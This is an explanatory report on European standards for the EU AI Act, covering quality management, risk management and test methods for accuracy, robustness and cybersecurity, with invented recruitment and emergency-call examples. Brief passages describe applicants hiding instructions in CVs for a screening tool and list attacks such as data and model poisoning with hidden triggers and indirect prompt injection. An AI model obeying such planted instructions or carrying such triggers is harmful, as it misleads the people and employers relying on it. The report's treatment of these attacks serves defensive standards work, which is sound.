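The provider must carry out post-market monitoring from when the AI system reaches the market or enters service until nobody uses it any more. Under clause 9.4, the provider gathers information from customers, users, logs, authorities and complaints, and tracks whether its safety measures work. It must also define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, which could be a single event, a number of events over a period or a gradual drift in performance.

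Monitoring is difficult for the applicant-ranking company because employers hold most of the relevant data, such as who got an interview and who did well in the job. CEN-CENELEC therefore require the provider to include monitoring duties in the instructions for use if monitoring is necessary to reduce the risk and the provider cannot detect problems without the customer's help. The company might ask employers to compare interview rates for women and men every quarter and report large differences, but employers may not do so.

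A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The clause on reporting sets these deadlines:

| Incident | Latest report to the authorities |
|---|---|
| Involving critical infrastructure | 2 days |
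| Involving a death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider must report an incident once it has established that its AI system caused it, or considers this reasonably plausible. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Because breaches of fundamental rights count, it would be a serious incident if the software had unlawfully screened out older applicants, even if nobody was physically hurt. The draft can give exact numbers here because the legislature had already chosen them.

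### Consulting the people affected

Annex A describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights an AI system could affect. The provider should identify the groups at risk, especially disadvantaged ones, and give them enough information to understand what the system could do to them. It should set clear objectives for the consultation, choose a method that suits the participants' ages and accessibility needs, and tell them the outcome. If it cannot reach the affected people, it should consult independent experts such as human rights organisations. Consultation should begin before design starts and continue through testing.

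One possible objective in the annex is to define which risks are acceptable. A provider's engineers have no better mandate than a standards committee to set thresholds for discrimination, but job applicants and trade unions could at least say how large a gap between groups they would consider unfair.

However, the annex is only informative, and the clauses that refer to it state that the provider "should consider" consultation. A provider that considers consulting people and decides not to has followed the recommendation. This wording is odd because one of the draft's examples calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about AI systems for recruiting or managing staff. An auditor could not fail the applicant-ranking company for ignoring the example, because examples in a standard do not create requirements.

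### What a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse

Annex D of the draft is a table that matches the draft's clauses on scope, documents, leadership, planning, support, product realisation, evaluation and improvement to similar clauses in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Two rows are blank: clause 4.4, on the strategy for complying with the law, and all of clause 9, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents.

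The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 is only a rough guide. It compares headings, and its rows are almost the same as those of Annex C, the crosswalk to ISO 9001. It pairs clause 8 of EN 18286, which has detailed rules on design, testing and data, with the much shorter clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 on carrying out planned risk assessments. It also shows no counterpart for clause 9 of EN 18286, although CEN-CENELEC state in a note that they took part of that clause, on documenting failures to meet requirements, word for word from ISO/IEC 42001.

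Going by the clauses themselves, a certified company such as a supplier of applicant-ranking software could expect roughly the following.

| Part of the system | What it can reuse | What it must change or add |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and policy | Assigned roles, management commitment, an existing policy document | A commitment to meet legal requirements, and named responsibility for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
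| Scope | The method for setting boundaries | A defined set of AI systems, with the legal requirements for each |
| Risk | The routine of assessing, treating and recording risks | A risk management system that meets Article 9 |
| Controls | Many existing measures | Every applicable requirement, with no statement of applicability to exclude some |
| Testing | Existing tests and results | Documented limits, and validation of each system before release |
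| Documents | Version control and storage | Technical documentation and instructions for use for each system |
| After release | Monitoring of the management system, and correction of faults | Monitoring of each product, incident reports within the deadlines, and procedures for dealing with authorities |

Naderi and colleagues similarly conclude that the two standards are most compatible in governance and least compatible in product controls, though they state that this is their own assessment. They compare the clauses on product realisation and operation to ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. A manufacturer of AI-based scanners that already follows ISO 13485 may therefore have less to add than a software company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The draft allows the manufacturer to build the new requirements into its existing system instead of running a second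 one.

EN 18286 is less useful for companies without high-risk AI systems. The online pharmacy could apply the standard's rules on testing and suppliers to its chatbot. But if quality means meeting legal requirements, and few of the Act's requirements apply to the company, a certificate of quality means very little. Naderi and colleagues warn that it "collapses toward an empty statement" unless the company declares what it is measuring itself against.

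### The legal effect of citation

Annex ZA of the October 2025 draft maps the Act to the standard's clauses. It covers all thirteen points of Article 17(1), Article 72 on post-market monitoring, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires technical documentation. Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements this annex covers. The presumption ends if the Commission removes the reference.

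Under the draft annex, clause 8.1 covers point (g), on risk management, only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 does not contain such a system and refers providers to another European draft, prEN 18228. A company that followed every clause of EN 18286 but had a poor method for assessing risks would not benefit from the presumption on this point.

The annex marks Article 17(2) as "not covered". That paragraph lets providers apply the requirements in proportion to their size, as long as they keep the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. According to Smith, the committee tried to avoid requirements that would be unsuitable for small companies, but wrote none that depend on company size. A start-up that wants to simplify its procedures therefore has to justify this using the Act itself. The annex does not list Article 17(3) or 17(4),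 which concern providers that already have quality or governance systems under other EU laws, such as banks and medical device makers.

The presumption may also not apply to Article 17 at all. In its request for the standards, the European Commission describes the presumption under Article 40 as covering "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15". Article 17 is not one of these because it places an obligation on the provider rather than a requirement on the product. On a strict reading, the presumption would cover only the sentence on technical documentation. Smith may have had this in mind when he wrote that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The Commission asked for a standard on this subject, reviewed it and cited it. An authority would therefore find it awkward to deny the presumption to a provider that followed the standard, but a court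 could still take the stricter view.

Even on the generous reading, the presumption covers the provider's management, not its product. If the applicant-ranking software discriminated, the company could not defend it by citing EN 18286.

The national editions of EN 18286 have no legal effect of their own. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* describes the British edition, which cannot create a presumption of conformity under UK law because the AI Act does not apply in the UK.

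### When a biometric system needs an outside assessor

Most providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU assess their own systems under Article 43, so a slide by Naderi and colleagues is wrong to state that any such provider will need a third-party assessment. A cited standard changes how easily the applicant-ranking company can prove compliance, but not who assesses its system.

Biometric systems are the exception. Suppose a company sells software that compares faces in a football stadium with a list of banned fans. If the company has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full, it can choose between two procedures.

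In the first, called internal control, the company itself verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and that the software meets the Act's product requirements. In the second, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Smith notes that the notified body also monitors the approved system and assesses proposed changes to it. If the notified body is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run its own.

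The company loses this choice if it has applied the standards or specifications only in part, or if none exist. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the company needs a notified body for the restricted part. Partial use may be common. For example, a company with no data on ethnicity might follow a data quality standard except for one clause about testing across ethnic groups, and would then need an outside assessor. The company itself decides whether it has applied a standard in full, which gives it a reason to judge leniently, and an authority might discover the mistake only after the software is in use.

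The stadium software company could not self-assess by applying EN 18286 alone, because Article 43 refers to standards for the product requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 mainly covers Article 17. The company would also need to apply the standards on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These were still drafts when BSI held its webinar in July 2026. If the Commission has neither cited these standards nor issued common specifications by December 2027, when the rules take effect, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body.

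## prEN 18228, the European draft standard for assessing the risks of an AI system

prEN 18228 is the European draft standard for the risk management system that Article 9 of the AI Act requires for every high-risk AI system. EN 18286 refers providers to it for this part of their duties. An international document on the same subject, ISO/IEC 23894, has existed since 2023, but it starts from a different definition of risk, so JTC 21 wrote a separate text.

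### Two definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the general international guideline on risk management, to AI. Both treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on the objectives of the organisation that follows the guideline.

prEN 18228 instead uses the AI Act's definition, the probability and severity of harm, and the harm must concern people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 text of the draft, damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can affect people in one of these ways. The scope excludes risks that organisations themselves face.

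*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, says that standards for the Act should address risks to individuals, which is fundamentally different from managing risks to an organisation's objectives. It also says that standards should cover the product from its conception to its updates after sale.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the definition. A firm sells a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects 4 percent of qualified applicants overall, but 9 percent of those over 50. Each year, 2,000 qualified people over 50 apply through the tool. It wrongly rejects 180 of them, 100 more than it would at the overall rate. Rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, so the firm estimates only a 1 percent chance of a claim in any year. A claim would cost it 500,000 euros, so its expected loss is 5,000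 euros a year. Fixing the problem would cost 40,000 euros a year.

| | Risk to the firm's finances | Risk to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome | A claim for 500,000 euros | The wrongful rejection of a qualified person |
| Probability | 1 percent a year | 9 percent for people over 50, 4 percent in general |
| Size of the problem | An expected loss of 5,000 euros a year | 100 extra wrongful rejections a year |
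| Decision on the fix | Too expensive | Necessary, if the firm tolerates a gap of at most 1 percentage point |

A firm that considers only its finances would leave the tool unchanged until the chance of a claim rose above 8 percent. The applicants' ignorance of what happened to them reduces the firm's risk but not their own loss. Conversely, a fault that doubled the firm's computing bill could be a serious risk under ISO 31000, but an Article 9 assessment would not cover it unless it also harmed people.

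A careful user of ISO/IEC 23894 could still avoid the error. ISO/IEC let organisations adapt the guidance to their own context, so the firm could set an objective that no age group's rate of wrongful rejection exceeds the general rate by more than 1 percentage point. The 5-point gap would then be a risk under ISO 31000 too. Before any European standard was available, Schuett suggested in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that providers could start from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. But a careless firm could follow the same guidance with profit as its main objective.

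The AI Act's definition is also limited, because it requires the firm to count the 100 people but does not determine whether 100 is too many.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify, estimate and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them. It must repeat the evaluation with data from post-market monitoring. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the recruitment firm does not have to address age discrimination across the labour market.

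The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. According to the European Commission, a provider that already has to manage risk under another EU law may combine the two procedures.

The draft standard is 71 pages long. Its clauses follow almost the same order as those of EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It also takes its definition of a risk management file from that standard. JTC 21 added separate clauses on acceptability criteria and testing, and an annex on fundamental rights.

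### Setting criteria before measuring

The provider first needs risk acceptability criteria, the draft's term for acceptance thresholds on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this step as defining how much risk is acceptable and on what basis. The criteria should come before measurement because a firm that has already measured a gap of 5 points will be tempted to set the threshold at 6.

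Clause 4.2 makes management responsible for the policy for establishing the criteria, and clause 4.4 covers how to set and update the criteria. The recruitment firm might choose the limit of 1 percentage point shown in the table. The criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A criterion is objective if an outsider can check it, so a limit of 10 points would be as objective as a limit of 1.

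Annex D concerns objective evidence for the criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as data from observation, measurement, tests or other means. For instance, the firm could measure how often experienced recruiters wrongly reject people over 50. If their rate were 5 percent, software with a rate of 9 percent would be hard to justify.

When the provider decides whether the system is fit for the market, it must also take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". CEN-CENELEC define this as what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which may not include the latest research. The firm would struggle to justify a gap of 5 points if most recruitment tools kept theirs below 2, but if they all had a gap of 5, the state of the art would give it no reason to improve.

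### From intended purpose to hazards

Clause 6 begins with the system's intended purpose, which the AI Act defines to include what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and advertising. If a provider's brochure recommends a hiring tool for "any vacancy", the provider cannot limit its risk analysis to warehouse jobs, even if it trained the tool only on those.

The provider must then consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional or unintentional and can involve other AI systems. An employer might let the tool reject people automatically even though the instructions call for a recruiter to check the rejections. Applicants might have a chatbot write CVs that contain hidden instructions for the tool.

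Next comes the search for hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and Annex B explains how it relates to the other terms. In the example, the chain could look like this:

- **Hazard:** the training data contain few people whom employers hired after the age of 50.
- **Risk scenario:** the tool learns to give lower scores to CVs with an early graduation date.
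- **Hazardous situation:** an employer uses the scores to decide whom to interview, and a qualified 56-year-old applies.
- **Harm:** she loses the chance of a job because of her age.

Breaking the problem up like this helps the firm see several places to intervene. It could collect better data, hide graduation dates from the tool, or require a recruiter to look at her CV before the employer rejects her. Annex A gives further examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to.

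### Estimation, evaluation and testing

The firm now estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Probability is easier to estimate because the firm can have recruiters assess a sample of applications and compare their judgements with the tool's. Severity varies more, since one person who misses an interview might find another job within a week while another stays unemployed until retirement. The firm has to decide whether to base its severity estimate on a typical case or a bad one, and an average would hide the people who suffer most.

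Under clause 7, the firm evaluates the risk by comparing its estimates with its criteria. A gap of 5 points is above the limit of 1, so the firm has to reduce the risk.

Under Clause 8, which covers testing, the provider needs a written test plan that describes the objectives of the tests and the means and schedule for achieving them, and keeps it in the risk management file. Under Article 9, one purpose of testing is to find the most suitable measures against a risk. The recruitment firm could remove graduation dates from half of its test CVs and see how far the gap shrinks. It would also have to work out how many CVs it needs to tell a real improvement from chance.

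Because some problems appear only in use, the draft also covers testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests in the place where people will use the system. In such a test, the firm might find that busy recruiters follow the tool's advice even when they can see that it is wrong. Participants may have to give informed consent.

### The order of risk controls

Article 9(5) sets an order of preference for controls, so the provider cannot simply choose the cheapest. Clause 9.1 of the draft covers how to apply such a hierarchy.

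| Order | Kind of control | In the recruitment tool | Rate for people over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | The original version | 9 percent |
| 1 | Eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible | Retrain the tool on better data and without graduation dates | 6 percent |
| 2 | Add protective measures for what remains | Send borderline rejections to a recruiter | 4.5 percent |
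| 3 | Inform and, where appropriate, train the users | Warn employers against automatic rejection | No measurable change |

The percentages are invented, but there is a good reason for the order. A better design works even if the employer isn't paying attention, a recruiter's check works only if the recruiter takes it seriously, and many people will not read a warning. Without the order, a provider could claim to have controlled a risk just by adding a paragraph to the instructions.

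The firm must verify that each measure works. Repeating the tests for other groups also makes sense, since a tool that no longer receives graduation dates might start to underrate recent graduates.

The residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. At a rate of 4.5 percent, the tool would still wrongly reject 90 qualified people over 50 each year, 10 more than at the general rate of 4 percent. The firm can accept this risk because the gap of half a percentage point is within its limit.

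It must then judge the overall residual risk against separate criteria, which clause 4.4.3 covers. Small risks can add up. The tool might work slightly less well for people over 50, people with foreign degrees and people with career gaps, yet stay within the limit for each group. A 58-year-old nurse who trained in Manila and took three years off to care for a parent could face all three disadvantages at once.

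### Review after release

Clause 11 requires a review of the risk management, and clause 12 covers how the provider collects and reviews information before and after release, and what action it takes. Suppose that a year after the launch, employers' data show that the gap has grown from 0.5 to 3 points because younger applicants have learned to write CVs that the tool rates highly. The risk has changed even though the software hasn't, so the firm would have to return to its analysis and choose new controls. Under EN 18286, it should already have a monitoring system that collects such data.

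### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the proposed Act's provision on acceptable risk "a normative statement" about how much risk European society will bear from useful but risky systems. They expected standards bodies to have great influence over how providers apply it. By leaving the level of acceptable risk open, JTC 21 has passed much of this influence to providers.

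There is a practical case for letting providers choose their own thresholds. The Joint Research Centre doubted that one standard could set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and wanted standards to require providers to show that the thresholds they choose are appropriate. The introduction to prEN 18228 also states that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular AI system. A later standard for recruitment software could therefore set a maximum gap, if someone with the authority to do so agreed on one.

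Until then, the lack of a set acceptable level of risk could cause legal disputes. Suppose the Commission cites the finished standard, and the firm sets its limit at 6 points, measures a gap of 5, and documents every step. The firm could then claim a presumption of conformity with Article 9. An authority might reply that the presumption applies only to the legal requirements the standard covers, and that a standard that sets no acceptable level of risk cannot cover whether a risk is acceptable. Or it could accept the presumption and try to rebut it, for example by showing that similar tools have much smaller gaps. Annex ZA of the final text, which will map the standard to the Act, may show which argument is better.

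### Can a standard protect fundamental rights?

The draft applies the same process to health, safety and fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) argues that a method from product safety cannot establish that a system respects people's rights. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment, but not fundamental rights. Whether someone has violated a right depends on context, and a court has to decide.

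They use fairness as an example because its technical definitions can conflict. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American offenders will commit another crime, was fair by one measure, but critics said it penalised African Americans by another.

The same thing can happen in recruitment. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 are qualified in group A but only 200 in group B. The tool has equal error rates for the two groups, wrongly rejecting 4 percent of qualified applicants and wrongly accepting 10 percent of unqualified ones. It accepts 480 qualified and 50 unqualified people from group A, and 192 qualified and 80 unqualified people from group B. An employer would find that 91 percent of the people it accepted from group A are qualified, but only 71 percent of those from group B, and might start to distrust group B. The employer could make these percentages equal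 only by giving the groups different error rates. A committee that put one of these measures into a standard would be choosing between two ideas of fairness.

Gornet and Maxwell point out, in discussing measures for face recognition, that averages can also hide unfairness. If a tool's error rate is 4 percent for nine groups and 9 percent for a tenth, the average across the groups is 4.5 percent, which looks harmless.

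They object to thresholds, arguing that a maximum level of unfairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination and that companies could stop improving once their systems were "fair enough". Under their proposal, standards would define measures, test methods and company procedures so that results could be compared. Regulators and judges would decide which measure matters in a given case and what result is acceptable.

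Annex C of the draft instead keeps rights within the risk management process. It covers how their protection varies and how to set criteria for deciding which interferences with them are acceptable. In law, an interference is anything that limits a right, whether or not it is justified. Under EU law, nothing can justify torture, but a limit on privacy can be lawful if it has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Criteria for rights can therefore include questions as well as numbers. The recruitment firm could ask whether it has a legitimate reason for using graduation dates and whether less intrusive information would be enough.

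This avoids a universal threshold for discrimination but leaves the judgement to the provider. Gornet and Maxwell accept that providers will evaluate their own risks, but question whether a company has the legitimacy to assess risks to fundamental rights without outside oversight. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess these risks without such oversight. Annex C is also only informative, so a provider could ignore it and choose "no unlawful discrimination" as its criterion, which is a reasonable goal but not something a tester can measure.

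This problem comes from the Act itself, not from JTC 21. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that the Act tells providers to reduce risks and accept what remains, which is "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". If the committee had left rights out of the standard, providers would have had the same duty with less help. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has interviewed providers and users of high-risk AI in areas such as employment, education and policing. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the agency's study found that an approach to AI based on fundamental rights is feasible.

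Gornet and Maxwell are persuasive about who should decide what is acceptable, but risk assessments should still cover rights. Unless the firm compares rejection rates by age, it may never discover the 100 extra rejections, and neither will a judge. Discrimination law still applies to firms that follow the standard, because the AI Act leaves existing law on fundamental rights and employment in force. A court could therefore find the tool discriminatory even if it met all of the firm's criteria. But this protects only applicants who find out what happened and sue, and the firm in the example put the chance of a claim at 1 percent.

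### Status in December 2026

prEN 18228 is still a draft. ETUC reports that JTC 21 finalised the text for the enquiry in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission first. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry, the enquiry began on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the end of July as its closing date. The German standards body took comments on a German and English edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), from 11 September to 11 November.

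The catalogue entry forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. The Commission would then have to cite the standard. It cited EN 18286 about three months after adoption. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would have legal effect around the end of June 2027, five months before the rules for standalone high-risk systems apply. Comments on the draft could delay it. The draft of EN 18286 received 1,288 comments in its enquiry and failed to get enough votes at that stage.

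While prEN 18228 is still a draft, providers can use international standards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a method that uses ISO/IEC 23894, ISO 31000 and several other standards to check compliance with Article 9. None of these standards gives a presumption of conformity. A provider could also start from prEN 18228, but according to its cover, the text may change without notice.

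## Standards for testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout its life. Accuracy is how often the system gets its task right, robustness is how well it copes with errors, faults and unfamiliar conditions, and cybersecurity is how well it withstands deliberate attacks. The article contains no metrics or minimum levels. Under Article 15(2), the Commission is to work with others on benchmarks and measurement methods. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) takes this as an admission that these are still lacking. EN 18286 and prEN 18228 both leave providers to set their own limits, so test standards are the next place to look for common limits.

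### What two laboratories must agree on

Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and flags those that need an ambulance immediately. The AI Act lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use. A contract requires the software to pass 90 percent of test cases. Two competent laboratories could test the same version and disagree on whether it passes, because the contract does not specify six things.

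| What a test method must fix | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Share of all calls sorted correctly | Share of life-threatening calls flagged |
| Test data | Calls from one large city | Calls from six regions, with many accents |
| Operating conditions | Clean recordings | Traffic noise and bad connections |
| Number of trials | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
| Random variation | One run per call | Three runs per call, all of which must be right |
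| Acceptance threshold | A score of at least 90 percent | At least 90 percent after allowing for chance |

The choice of property alone can reverse the result. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 calls are life-threatening, and the software flags 35 of them, plus 20 that are not. It sorts 965 calls correctly, or 96.5 percent, and passes at the first laboratory. But it finds only 70 percent of the life-threatening calls, so it fails at the second. Software that never flagged anything would still sort 95 percent correctly.

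The right measure depends on which error does more damage. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos if that keeps the harmful ones out. A shop that uses AI to spot shoplifters may accept false alarms so that it misses few thieves.

Many AI systems can give different answers to the same input, so a test score depends on how the laboratory counts repeated runs. If the emergency software has a 90 percent chance of being right each time it processes a call, its expected score is 90 percent with one run per call. If the laboratory runs each call three times and takes the majority answer, the expected score rises to 97.2 percent. If all three answers must be right, it falls to 72.9 percent.

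Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that laboratories should not expect identical outputs from such systems. They define reproducibility as how stable the measured properties remain under controlled variation. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and the random number generator's starting values to get a baseline. It would then vary the conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the results differ between runs and between computers.

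### Why "90 percent" is incomplete

Now suppose the laboratories agree on everything except the number of calls and the rule for passing. The software passes 92 of 100 calls at the first laboratory and 920 of 1,000 at the second. Both scores are 92 percent, but they are not equally good evidence. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the true pass rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of cases. For 92 of 100, the interval runs from 87 to 97 percent. For 920 of 1,000, it runs from 90.3 to 93.7 percent. The first result is compatible with software that is below the limit, while the second is fairly strong evidence that the software is above it.

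Whether the software passes then depends on the decision rule.

| Decision rule | Passes needed out of 100 | Passes needed out of 1,000 | Verdict on 92 of 100 | Verdict on 920 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is at least 90 percent | 90 | 900 | Pass | Pass |
| The whole interval is at or above 90 percent | 95 | 918 | Fail | Pass |
| Some of the interval is at or above 90 percent | 83 | 880 | Pass | Pass |

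The choice of rule also determines who bears the risk of an unlucky sample. Under the first rule, software with a true pass rate of 88 percent would pass a test of 100 calls about one time in three. With 1,000 calls, its chance drops to about 3 percent. The second rule protects callers better but often fails good software. Software with a true pass rate of 92 percent would fail the 100-call test about four times in five. The third rule favors the company when the result is uncertain, and testing fewer calls makes the result more uncertain.

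A method also has to limit repeat attempts. If the company with the 88 percent software can take the 100-call test three times, with fresh calls each time, and submit its best result, its chance of passing under the first rule rises from a third to about 70 percent.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. A thousand calls from Vienna give a narrow interval for Vienna, but the software may be much less accurate for callers from rural Tyrol.

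### Robust in what respect, and against what

Robustness is harder to test than accuracy because the laboratory must also choose which disturbances to introduce. A system is commonly defined as robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Tamponi and colleagues consider this definition too abstract to use because it does not specify which changes count as small or which outputs matter. They ask for testers to specify both the aspect of performance that must remain stable ("robustness of what") and the disturbances it must withstand ("robustness to what").

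For example, the emergency software might find 94 percent of life-threatening calls in clean recordings, 92 percent with traffic noise and 75 percent when the caller whispers, as someone hiding from a burglar might. If the method allows a drop of 3 percentage points, the software is robust to traffic noise but not to whispering. A laboratory that tested only traffic noise would call it robust.

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One team tested a network for detecting kidney cancer in tissue samples with six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths. The other trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays as well, without manipulating any. Both teams measured how well the network could tell diseased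 from healthy cases, before and after introducing the manipulated or American images. But a good result in one test would be almost no guide to the result in the other. Tamponi and colleagues attribute such differences to the use case, the data and the type of model.

### The international standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. Its first part distinguishes three families of methods. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops compared with undisturbed data. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Formal methods use mathematical proof. A typical proof shows that for a given input x, the network f gives the same answer for every input x′ within a distance ε of x:

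f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A proof of this kind covers every possible small change, including those that no tester tried. But formal methods depend on restrictive assumptions, and someone must still choose ε and decide how to measure distance. For the emergency software, a proof about small changes in volume would not cover a caller who switches from German to Turkish.

Part 1 is a technical report from 2021 and sets no requirements. The identical European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), provides background on existing methods. The Commission has never cited it, so it gives no presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. Part 2 covers formal methods in more detail, and Part 3 will do the same for statistical ones. ETUC reported that the draft of Part 3 was out for ballot until 27 April 2026. The series describes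 methods but does not set acceptance thresholds for particular products; those have to come from elsewhere.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI in general. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed it as under development in July 2026. Until SC 42 finishes the series, laboratories cannot rely on it for a common method, let alone a common threshold.

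Some draft standards for particular tasks come closer to a test method. ISO/IEC 23282 would define ways to evaluate systems that process language, and set requirements for applying the metrics and for the resources used in testing. That could help two laboratories test the emergency software in the same way. A European draft for computer vision, prEN 18281, has been through public consultation, and Danish Standards expects a new vote once the committee has dealt with the comments.

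### The European drafts on accuracy and robustness

JTC 21 originally planned one standard, prEN 18229-2, for both accuracy and robustness. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, it would set "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply to AI in any sector, and provide a method for adapting them to particular uses. In February 2026, the committee was about to send a draft to the Commission.

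The plan then changed, and by July the number prEN 18229-2 belonged to a draft on transparency. DIN lists accuracy and robustness as two new projects, prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5, both begun on 4 August 2026. The change of numbers can mislead providers that use the non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. The guide highlights prEN 18229-2 as an important technical reference, but providers that look up that number will now find requirements about transparency.

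The new draft on accuracy is meant to contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is "not specific to any particular sector". Such a standard could specify how the makers of the emergency software should choose and report a metric, but it probably could not set a pass rate that also suits exam grading and border control.

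Time is also short. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the drafts on accuracy and robustness would have to go out for enquiry in early December 2026 to have legal effect when the rules for standalone high-risk systems begin a year later. DIN's project pages list no draft of either.

### The European draft on cybersecurity

The statistics above are a poor guide to security because an attacker does not choose emergency calls at random. Suppose a manipulated recording has a 0.1 percent chance of fooling the software. In a test with 100 such recordings, probably none would succeed, but an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A security test therefore has to specify how much the attacker knows about the system, which methods they can use and how often they can try.

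prEN 18282 supports Article 15(5), the Act's provision on cybersecurity. It covers the weaknesses peculiar to AI and leaves ordinary computer security, such as passwords and firewalls, to other standards. The draft groups the problems under five headings, which could affect the emergency software as follows.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants recordings of heart attacks, labelled as harmless, in the training data |
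| Model poisoning | A speech model from another company contains a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial attack | Noise that people barely notice makes the software mishear a word |
| Confidentiality attack | An outsider uses repeated queries to extract callers' medical details |
| Model flaw | The software has too few constraints on what it may do |

For each of these, the draft has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving the problem, and on limiting its consequences. Another clause covers threats to generative AI, such as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the system later reads.

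Clause 11, on testing, includes tests of resistance to poisoning, tests with adversarial inputs, and red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker. It also specifies when in a system's life to test and has a section on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

The draft gives "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves a particular security goal, according to its scope in iTeh Standards' catalogue. These criteria need not be numerical, and the clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate thresholds for each attack and type of system. The introduction also lets a provider use other measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the alternatives in its documentation. This is sensible because new attacks appear constantly, but it is another reason two providers could run different tests.

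The draft takes its general definition of risk from the AI Act but defines "cybersecurity risk" separately, as potential loss or disruption from an incident. A note mentions harm to an organisation. A company that uses the cybersecurity definition still has to assess harm to people in its overall risk management, and the draft's security analysis contributes to that risk management.

The enquiry on prEN 18282 ended on 30 July 2026, and the forecast publication date in the catalogue is 12 January 2027. Work on cybersecurity is therefore further along than work on accuracy and robustness, although the Commission would still have to cite the finished text.

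### A trial without a standard

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* shows what a provider can do in the meantime. Its three authors tried to certify a facial emotion recognition system themselves, using a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire about six aspects of an AI system: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Fraunhofer finished writing the catalogue before the AI Act was final.

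The system belongs to an art installation called RIOT. A webcam captures the viewer's face, and the film continues differently depending on whether the viewer appears angry, afraid, calm or surprised. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the researchers rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

The rebuilt version named the right emotion in 53.88 percent of cases, but its average confidence was only about 27 percent, close to the 25 percent that guessing among four emotions would give. Its entropy, a measure of indecision, was 1.38, just below the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The researchers had missed this uncertainty in an earlier assessment based on documents and found it only when they ran technical tests. They could not assess fairness because they did not know the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in the images.

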